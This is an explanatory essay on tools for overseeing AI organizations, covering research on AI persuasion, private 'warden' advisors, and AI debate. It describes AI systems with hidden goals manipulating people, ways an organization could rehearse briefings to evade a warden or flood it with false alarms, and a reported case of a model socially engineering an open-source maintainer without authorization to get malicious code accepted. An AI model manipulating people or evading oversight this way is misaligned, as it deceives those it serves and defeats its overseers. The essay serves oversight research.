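# Independent AI Advisors and AI Debate as Tools for Overseeing Powerful AI Organizations

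## What persuasive advantage does a supervised AI organization have?

Overseers of an AI organization, such as inspectors, ombudsmen or parliamentary committees, check what it does from outside its chain of command. The organization may be a company, a state project or an international body, as long as it trains or runs very capable AI. Overseers have always depended heavily on what the organization tells them. Now the organization can also have its own AI prepare the briefing, answer the questions and draft a reply to every objection, and this AI may argue better than any official the overseer has dealt with.

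Researchers have proposed two remedies. One is an AI advisor that works for the overseer, reads what the organization says and gives private advice about it. An experiment has tested such an advisor, called a warden. The other remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge (a person or a weaker AI model) picks one. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for one answer, which may be wrong. An ordinary official briefing is already close to a consultancy, since the panel hears one well-prepared party defend one answer.

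### The panel and the training run

Suppose an agreement caps any single training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An organization reports that its latest run stayed under the cap, and a panel must decide whether the report is true. The organization says it ran 20,000 chips for 100 days, that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the chips averaged 40% of that peak speed. That comes to about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the cap. At 60% of peak speed, the same run would have used about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations and broken the agreement. The figures are invented, but a real panel would also be unable to tell 40% from 60% by walking through the building. It would need the logs, which the organization keeps.

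The organization has three advantages over this panel, which are easy to confuse. The first is an information gap, because its staff can read the logs and the panel cannot. The second is a capability gap, because its AI is more capable than anything the panel can call on. This is a difference in skill between parties who look at the same material, so it would remain even if the organization handed over every log. The panel might then see that power use dipped on day 61 but be unable to tell whether the cause was an outage or a second job that nobody reported.

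The last advantage is persuasion. A panel with the full logs and a first-rate analyst could still side with the organization because the organization's AI answered everything fluently and at length. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The distinction is sensible, but a panel without the logs will often be unable to tell whether a briefing is persuasion or manipulation.

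### How large the lead is

The most direct evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI) and two London and Californian universities released in June. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They did not learn whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The persuader's effect is the difference between these participants and a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

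The AI was more persuasive than every group of people the researchers recruited. The groups were 132 ordinary online workers; 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament that started with 1,154 people; 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions; and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

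| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two studies, since averages can hide a few exceptional individuals. None of them reliably beat the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

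Coaching helped little. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They gained one point, which is within the range of chance. The gap closed when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed. Before that, it had been writing 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

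The AI's lead seems to come from the volume of its claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and across all the human and AI groups the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well (75%). Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, which ought to worry the panel. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". These correlations across groups do not show why more claims persuade, but they give no reason to expect that a briefing with forty claims about chip utilization would be less persuasive if a dozen of them were false.

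A shift on an attitude scale may not predict how a panel will rule, though, because a ruling is an act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), earlier work from some of the same researchers, found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had run real campaigns for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, objects that the paper overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence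 about larger donations. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to a ruling that could halt a project worth billions.

The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month. If panels behave like survey participants, waiting a month between a briefing and a vote would reduce the briefing's effect by more than half. This would be a simple precaution, provided the organization does not use the month for further briefings.

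### Why the effect is hard to find outside the laboratory

Several writers have pointed out that elections and public opinion mostly do not show the effects we would expect by now if AI were this persuasive. The best-controlled evidence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a field experiment, published in late November, with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against the user's existing view on a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.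 Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects looser evidence from real campaigns. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have volunteered their attention and do not hold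 their views very firmly.

The polling miss is weak evidence about AI either way, because advertisements differ from conversations and many things move a midterm election. The reply rate is more informative, but it measures whether people will talk to a chatbot at all and is weak evidence of how the conversation affects them. Simon also sees getting someone's attention, rather than persuading them, as the bottleneck. Linch, who counts mass persuasion and relationship-building as well as argument, places current AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional, and admits to trusting a general impression of real-world effects over the experiments.

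### Which setting a briefing resembles

Inspectors have to listen, because their job includes attending the briefing, reading the annexes and asking follow-up questions. The difficulty of getting people's attention, which protects voters, is therefore mostly absent. The persuasion is also open, as it was in the one conversation that moved people by 0.36 standard deviations in Kalla's experiment. In both respects, the panel's situation is much closer to a laboratory experiment than to an election.

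People who review others' submissions are also a natural target. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions an incident from the summer in which a model trying to solve a cyber security challenge used social engineering, without authorization, on the maintainer of an open-source project to get malicious code accepted. One incident cannot show how well such attempts work, but it does show a model targeting a reviewer who stood in the way of its task.

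Unlike survey participants, however, inspectors have training and expect the organization to plead its own case. Experiments disagree about whether expecting persuasion protects people from it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial with 1,500 people in Britain in which a chatbot was less persuasive when participants saw a card quoting its instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), experimenters told people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, and belief in the theory still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than when people weren't told. One possible explanation is that the AI in that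 last experiment had good evidence, which a warning gives people no reason to reject. Differences in subject or in the wording of the warnings could explain the conflict equally well.

Knowing the subject seems to help people resist persuasion somewhat. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. But these were online participants with ordinary knowledge of British politics. A professional auditor of data centres might resist far better, or might be more confident without resisting any better.

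The habit of arguing back, which is part of an inspector's job, may matter more than knowledge in resisting persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to the same kind of language model, but some participants believed their partner was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. The organization might also send a human official to deliver what its AI has written. The panel would then probably argue more, and the official could speak only at human speed, which is roughly the condition under which coached experts matched the AI. The organization would regain its advantage in the written annexes, which an AI can produce at any length overnight. However, written text is less persuasive than conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational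 AI* found that a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a single message from the same model.

A briefing by the organization's AI would therefore probably shift a panel's views, but by less than it shifts a survey participant's. No one will know how much less until someone runs the experiment on working inspectors.

### What it would mean to neutralize the advantage

A persuasive briefing helps the panel reach the right answer when its claim is true, for example that the training run stayed under the cap. Most persuasion experiments use policy questions with no agreed right answer, so they cannot show whether people were informed or misled. A few experiments can, including *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), in which people took a quiz for a reward while a persuader pushed them towards one of the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now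 an old model, was more persuasive than humans who had a financial stake in the result. It raised the quiz-takers' accuracy when it argued for correct answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones.

It would be convenient if truth had a built-in edge, but the evidence for one is weak. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could push belief substantially in both directions, and participants trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. (A later correction did undo the damage, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to give overseers a second opinion.)

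Experience with a bad source does not reliably help either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of conversations about reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. A panel nearly always lacks such feedback, because no one tells it the correct answer after it rules on the training run.

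The sensible standard is therefore accuracy. A remedy neutralizes the organization's persuasive advantage if the overseer's decisions are as accurate as they would be without the persuasion. For example, a panel reviewing 100 reports about training runs, half of them false, might work from the documents alone and correctly judge 35 of the 50 true reports and 35 of the 50 false ones, for a total of 70. Rejecting every report would not be a remedy, because the panel would catch all 50 false ones but get only 50 of the 100 right.

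Total accuracy can also mislead. Suppose that after persuasive briefings the panel accepts 48 of the true reports and catches only 22 of the false ones. It still gets 70 right, but 28 false reports now pass, up from 15. Overseers most need to know how many false reports pass, so they should measure accuracy on those reports separately.

With a remedy that met this standard, the panel would still make the 30 mistakes it made from the documents alone. Those mistakes come from the information gap and the capability gap. If a log is missing, the remedy is a rule that makes the organization hand it over.

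## Does a private AI advisor protect people from manipulation?

An AI advisor can warn the panel when a briefing is pressuring or misleading its members, though it cannot produce a missing log. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of advisor, called a warden, and measured both the manipulation it prevents and the good decisions it spoils.

### How a warden works

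The warden is an ordinary language model with about a page of instructions. On each turn of a conversation, the other AI sends the person a message. The warden then reads the whole conversation so far, but not the other AI's private reasoning, and either writes a note that only the person can see or stays silent. The person then replies, and makes a decision after the last turn. The warden never communicates with the other AI and cannot block or rewrite its messages. The person can ignore any of the warden's notes.

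The warden's instructions are to write a note when it sees false urgency, guilt, borrowed authority, inconsistent claims, attempts to get around a procedure, or pressure that grows after the person resists. It should stay silent when the request looks routine, when the person is coping well, or when it has nothing new to add. Each note rates the risk as medium or high and gives a warning of two or three sentences with one concrete action. In one conversation, an AI coding assistant asked to use a participant's entire home directory as the workspace for a website. The warden pointed out that this would expose all the participant's personal files, which a website project does not need.

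Suppose the panel asks why power use dipped on day 61 of the training run, and the organization's AI replies that further delay would let a rival overtake the country. A warden might point out that the reply appeals to urgency without answering the question, and suggest that the panel ask for that day's job records.

### What it did for 120 people

Wachowiak and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and recruited 120 people online. Each person had four conversations of 9 to 11 turns, two with an honest AI and two with an adversary, an AI with a hidden goal. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations and the rest had none. The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

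Without a warden, the adversary got the decision it wanted in 65.4% of conversations. With one, it succeeded in 30.4%. The effect varied between the four scenarios:

| Scenario | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success with a warden (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Choice of a worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 |
| File access | Access to the person's whole home directory | 39 |
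| Board pitch | Support for a bold strategy that the data did not favour | 38 |
| Hiring | Choice of the weaker of two candidates | 19 |

The hiring result could be due to chance. With 120 people split across two groups and four scenarios, each row of the table compares two sets of only about 30 conversations, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. In some conversations the adversary also had the participant's personality scores and answers about programming and investing. This information did not detectably help the adversary, which is mildly reassuring for panel members whose careers and opinions are public.

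The experiment cannot show whether people with a warden decided as well as they would have without the persuasion. Every participant talked to either an adversary or an honest assistant, so we do not know how many would have chosen the weaker candidate or the expensive fund on their own. If 30% would have, the warden removed the whole effect of the manipulation, but if only 10% would have, more than a third of the effect remained.

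### When the false alarms are worth it

Wardens also raise suspicion of honest AIs. When the other AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often mistook ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment scenario, it treated an honest AI's focus on the best expected return as possible manipulation.

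Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how many briefings are manipulative. Call that share *p*, and let *k* be the cost of a successful manipulation, measured in good decisions lost to false alarms. For every 100 manipulative briefings the warden prevents 35 bad decisions (65.4 − 30.4), and for every 100 honest ones it spoils 8.6 good decisions. The warden pays when

35.0 × *k* × *p* > 8.6 × (1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > 8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0 × *k*).

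If both errors are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. If 10 of 100 briefings are manipulative, the warden would prevent 3.5 bad decisions and spoil 7.7 good ones. If 30 are manipulative, it would prevent 10.5 and spoil 6. If being manipulated is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 8.6/358.6, or about 2.4%.

For an overseer, the consequences of a mistake are probably closer to the second case. If the panel wrongly doubts a true report about a training run, it usually requests more records and loses a few weeks, but if it accepts a false report, a prohibited model may stay in use. Some of the "spoiled" decisions were also not obviously bad. In the file scenario, people who had a warden often refused to give the honest assistant access to a whole folder but offered to upload the files it needed, which most security officers would approve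 of.

The thresholds are rough because the 8.6 points come from an exploratory comparison in a small sample. The thresholds also vary by setting. In hiring, where the warden prevented less manipulation and raised more false alarms than average, the equal-cost threshold would be above 31%.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, with language models playing the person, the adversary and the warden. Wardens cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but they also reduced good decisions with an honest AI by 14.8 percentage points. At these rates, wardens help on balance if more than about 40% of conversations involve an adversary, assuming that being manipulated is as harmful as missing a good decision. If manipulation is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 6%.

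The simulations also varied the warden's capability, while the adversary was always the strongest of three models from one developer's family. The adversary succeeded in 13.5% of conversations when the warden was the weakest of the three, 12.8% with the middle model and 10.8% when the warden was as capable as the adversary. Most of the protection therefore came from having any warden at all, so an oversight body that cannot obtain the best models can still get most of this protection, at least if the capability gap is no wider than that between models in the same family. However, the simulated people followed the warden's advice against an adversary much more closely than real people did, so these results are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting what a panel would do.

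Some of the benefit may come from wariness alone. Telling the simulated person to look out for manipulation worked nearly as well as some wardens, though several wardens did better. The content of the notes also mattered, since the adversary's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed warning of risk. Nobody has yet repeated that comparison with people.

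### What a warden can see

The result in hiring may be weak because a slanted comparison of two job candidates looks much like a fair one. By contrast, a request for someone's whole home directory is visibly excessive, and anyone can work out a fund's expected return from its payoffs and fees. If this is right, wardens work best when the conversation itself contains the information needed to expose the manipulation.

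Two other experiments suggest that detecting manipulation is harder than getting people to heed a warning. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. For about half of them, the screen labelled manipulative replies and explained the tactic and the hidden motive. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others, a reduction of 78%. But the labels came from the manipulative AI's own plan, which it wrote before each reply. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The 78% reduction is therefore closer to what a perfect detector could achieve than to what an overseer could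 achieve in practice. The study also had no group that talked to an honest AI, so it could not measure the harm from false alarms.

A detector that read only the text did help in a smaller experiment. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that slipped in flattery, biased recommendations and other manipulative moves. An animated dog barked when a separate model detected one. Participants who could simply dismiss the warning followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for those who got no warnings. Half of the people without warnings chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those with dismissable warnings. The researchers had scripted the manipulation to fit five definitions that they also gave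 the detector, which must have made detection easier. The detector still raised about four false alarms over the 18 messages meant to be honest.

In that experiment, making people write a reply to each warning did not clearly help. They followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not reliably different from the rate among people who saw no warnings. Although the dismissable warnings changed what people did, 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. Asking panel members whether they noticed any manipulation would therefore be a poor way to find out whether their advisor is working.

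The hardest case for the panel is a false statement made without any manipulative tactic. If the organization's AI says politely and briefly that the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed when the true figure was 60%, a warden that reads only the conversation will find no manipulation to flag. At best, it can tell the panel to ask for the logs. An advisor to overseers would therefore need to read the records as well as the briefing.

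### An adversary that knows about the warden

The adversary in the warden study seems not to have known about the warden. Its published instructions do not mention one, and Wachowiak and colleagues report no test in which the adversary knew of a warden or adapted to it. The 30.4% figure therefore applies to an adversary that made no attempt to avoid detection.

A real organization would know that its inspectors had an AI advisor, because public bodies announce what they buy and the advisor would be hard to keep secret. The organization could obtain the same or a similar model, test thousands of draft briefings on it, and use the most persuasive one that triggers no warning. It could also provoke false alarms on harmless points until the inspectors stopped reading the advisor's notes.

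A briefing rehearsed this way could probably stay mostly as persuasive while giving a warden of this design little to report. Dropping guilt and false urgency might weaken it somewhat, but in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders seemed to come from the number of factual claims it made, and the warden's instructions do not list a large number of claims as a warning sign. An overseer could reduce the risk by keeping the advisor's instructions secret and changing them often, or by having the advisor check a random sample of claims against the records regardless of the briefing's tone.

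All of the simulations together cost about $1,050, so researchers could afford to test this by letting an adversary practise against a warden and then measuring how much of the protection remains with people. Until someone does, the warden results are best read as an upper estimate of the protection against a well-prepared organization.

The overseer could also benefit if the organization knows about the advisor, since it may attempt less manipulation if it expects to be exposed. If this deterrence pushed the share of manipulative briefings below the break-even threshold, the advisor would look like a waste of money even though it was preventing manipulation.

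### An advisor that the organization wins over

The advisor reads everything the organization's AI writes, so the organization can try to persuade the advisor too. An experiment in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) suggests what might happen to the panel if the organization succeeded. Sasaki and Inaba had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI that tried to persuade them to eat better. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation, and the first AI tried to persuade it too.

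Yuu began by raising doubts. In two groups, it was then instructed to give in on the third of five turns, and in another it stayed unconvinced throughout. Participants' own acceptance of the argument jumped on the turn when Yuu gave in. When Yuu stayed unconvinced, their attitudes changed 0.36 points less on a five-point scale than those of people who had no companion. Attitudes changed most when Yuu had a friendly chat with the participant before the discussion and later gave in, 0.43 points more than when it gave in without the chat.

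A persuaded companion did not produce significantly more attitude change than having no companion. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a resistant advisor protects people than that a persuaded one is worse than having none. Either way, an overseer whose advisor has been persuaded loses the protection it thinks it has. The chat result adds to the concern, because a panel that has worked with the same advisor for years will have had many friendly chats with it.

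The result may not apply directly to oversight. Eating regular meals is good advice, so nobody in the experiment was being misled. Participants had also practised rating whether an AI had accepted an argument, which must have made Yuu's change of mind easy to notice. And Yuu spoke openly to everyone, whereas a warden advises in private. A warden that the organization has persuaded might go quiet, and the panel would take its silence as a sign that the briefing was sound.

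As a precaution, the advisor could write down its assessment of the documents before it reads the briefing. If it later changes its mind, the panel can ask which new fact changed it. This would not protect against an advisor with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve the organization from the start.

### Relying on the advisor too much

Even an uncorrupted AI advisor will make mistakes, and people tend to follow AI advice more than they should. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. Across their experiments, reliance on the AI was usually high from the first conversations. The panel would therefore probably trust a new advisor before having evidence that it was reliable.

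AI advice also makes people less willing to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI would nearly always get wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

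When offered small payments for right answers and charged penalties for wrong ones, people consulted the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it. When the advice appeared automatically, as a warden's notes do, 7% of answers were "I don't know" even with money at stake, compared with 39% when there was no AI. The questions were built to make the AI fail, so the results are weak evidence of how much harm an ordinary advisor does. They do point to a particular danger for overseers. When the logs are missing, "we cannot tell" is the correct finding about the training run, and a fluent advisor may make the panel less likely to reach it.

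Presenting the advice more fully does not solve the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. With a richer display of the advice, people followed it more often when it was right (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), but rejected it less often when it was wrong (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The richer display made people trust the advice more but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

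### Whether AI criticism helps people find errors

A warden watches for manipulation, but an advisor could also check the organization's claims. Researchers have studied this kind of help for several years, mostly as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in computer code. It did this better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model by itself.

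Later work made the 2022 result look less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed its data and found that some of the gain probably came from people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy fails for people with no independent knowledge, such as the panel. In their own experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Their accuracy after consulting it was 71%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate on the questions it had got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

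How much an AI advisor helps depends considerably on the form its help takes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked people to check whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate, and gave different groups different parts of a fact-checking assistant's work. The study focused on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. People working alone judged 69.3% of these correctly, while those who saw only the assistant's search results and the quotations it had selected judged 73.3% correctly. None of the other forms of help reliably improved accuracy.

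Search results and quotations alone raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences the assistant had judged correctly, and did no harm on those it had got wrong. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better on the first group and much worse on the second. This favours giving the panel an advisor that puts the relevant line of the power log next to the relevant line of the briefing and leaves the verdict to the members. The finding is in slight tension with the simulations in which a warden's explanations worked better than a warning alone, but the recipients there were language models that followed almost any advice against an adversary. A note can also explain what to check without giving the answer.

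With practice, unassisted checkers improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. In that later round, even the quotations no longer helped people on the hard sentences, and showing them the assistant's complete output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Professional inspectors start with more practice than online workers, so they might gain less from an advisor than most of these experiments suggest.

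The most encouraging result comes from work that resembles an inspection. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing court cases in which a creditor can win because the debtor has not responded. Reviewers must check the creditor's documents against a list of legal requirements, such as the balance owed and the date of the last payment. With an assistant that cited the documents, they made 47–62% fewer errors on three of the requirements and took 24–34% less time. Reviewers could look up the answers in the files. A panel could do the same if it had the organization's logs, but not if it had only the organization's word.

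AI critics can also find problems that experts overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 comments on 82 papers from Nature's family of journals. The AI reviewers' comments were more often correct, important and well supported than those of the best-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers were especially thorough at comparing different parts of a paper and inspecting code, and an inspector of training runs needs both skills. But their comments overlapped with each other far more than human reviewers' comments did, so a panel that can afford two reviewers would probably learn more from one AI advisor and one independent engineer than from two AI advisors.

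## How does AI debate work, and why might the truthful side win?

In a debate, each AI can attack what the other has just said, so the organization's AI has to answer criticism. It never has to answer a warden's comments on a briefing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check directly.

### The rules

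In the simplest version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Because the game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), neither gains by covering for the other.

Training repeats the debate procedure over many questions and reinforces whatever behaviour wins. If true answers win more often than false ones, the models should learn to give true answers, and people could then accept a trained model's opening answer without a debate. An oversight panel would instead hold a live debate on one question, between systems it may not have trained.

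Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. A debater loses by switching answers or by having any one point refuted. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument through what might be thousands of points and counterpoints, and the debaters choose that line by attacking wherever the other side looks weakest.

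All of this rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to be consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. In an informal game, Irving and colleagues had two people argue about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and let each reveal a single pixel to the judge. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then there should also be green just above or below it. Players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether the premise holds for harder subjects is an empirical question.

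A debater can also argue that nobody can settle the question, which may be true when logs are missing, and the judge should reward that argument if it succeeds.

### From a disputed total to one record

Suppose the logs of the training run consist of 1,000 records, each covering 2.4 hours of activity on the whole cluster. The organization's AI claims that the records add up to 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, under the cap of 10²⁶, while the overseer's AI claims 1.04 × 10²⁶, over it. Both AIs can read every record, but the panel has time for only a few.

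The organization's AI first gives one total for records 1 to 500 and another for records 501 to 1,000, and the panel checks that the two add up to 6.9 × 10²⁵. If the overall total is false, at least one of these must be false too, so the overseer's AI picks a half whose total it disputes. The organization's AI then splits that half in the same way. Ten splits reduce the records in dispute from 1,000 to one. The organization's AI has now committed to a figure for that record, perhaps 6.9 × 10²² operations, and the panel opens the record and finds 1.04 × 10²³.

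The panel has done ten additions and read one record. A million records would need only twenty splits. If the organization's total is correct, the overseer's AI gains nothing by disputing it, because every sequence of splits ends at a record that matches. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number, and the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime.

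Debate can make up for a judge's lack of time or skill, but only if the judge can see the last record and that record is genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. If the organization has altered its logs to match its report, the splits will lead to an altered record and the organization will win. The overseer's AI must also be able to read all 1,000 records, or it will not know which half to dispute.

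### What a judge could settle in principle

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the computing resources needed to answer them. They replace the human judge with a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Complexity theorists consider such a procedure fast, unlike one whose running time doubles with every added character.

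With a single adviser, a fast judge can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. "Does one of these records show a breach?" is such a question, since the adviser can point to the record. Proving that no record shows a breach is harder, because the adviser has nothing to point to. Adding a second debater who wins by producing a breach helps, because if that debater cannot produce one, the judge can conclude that there is none.

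In symbols, let *q* be the question and *H* the judge's final check. With one adviser, the answer is yes if some piece of evidence *x* passes the check:

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

In a debate, the answer is yes if Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the exchange passes the check:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

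Each extra round extends the range of questions the judge can settle. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player would win a game of Go of limited length if both played perfectly. Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

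The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that both debaters always find the best possible statement, even if that requires an astronomically long search. It also assumes that the judge applies the check without error. It shows that a suitable check exists for every question in PSPACE, but not that a panel's judgement amounts to such a check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise relies on experiments with people to determine whether human judges are good enough.

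### The first experiment

The experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits, because language models were then too weak to debate. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from only six randomly chosen pixels. The two debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then chose the claim that fitted those pixels better.

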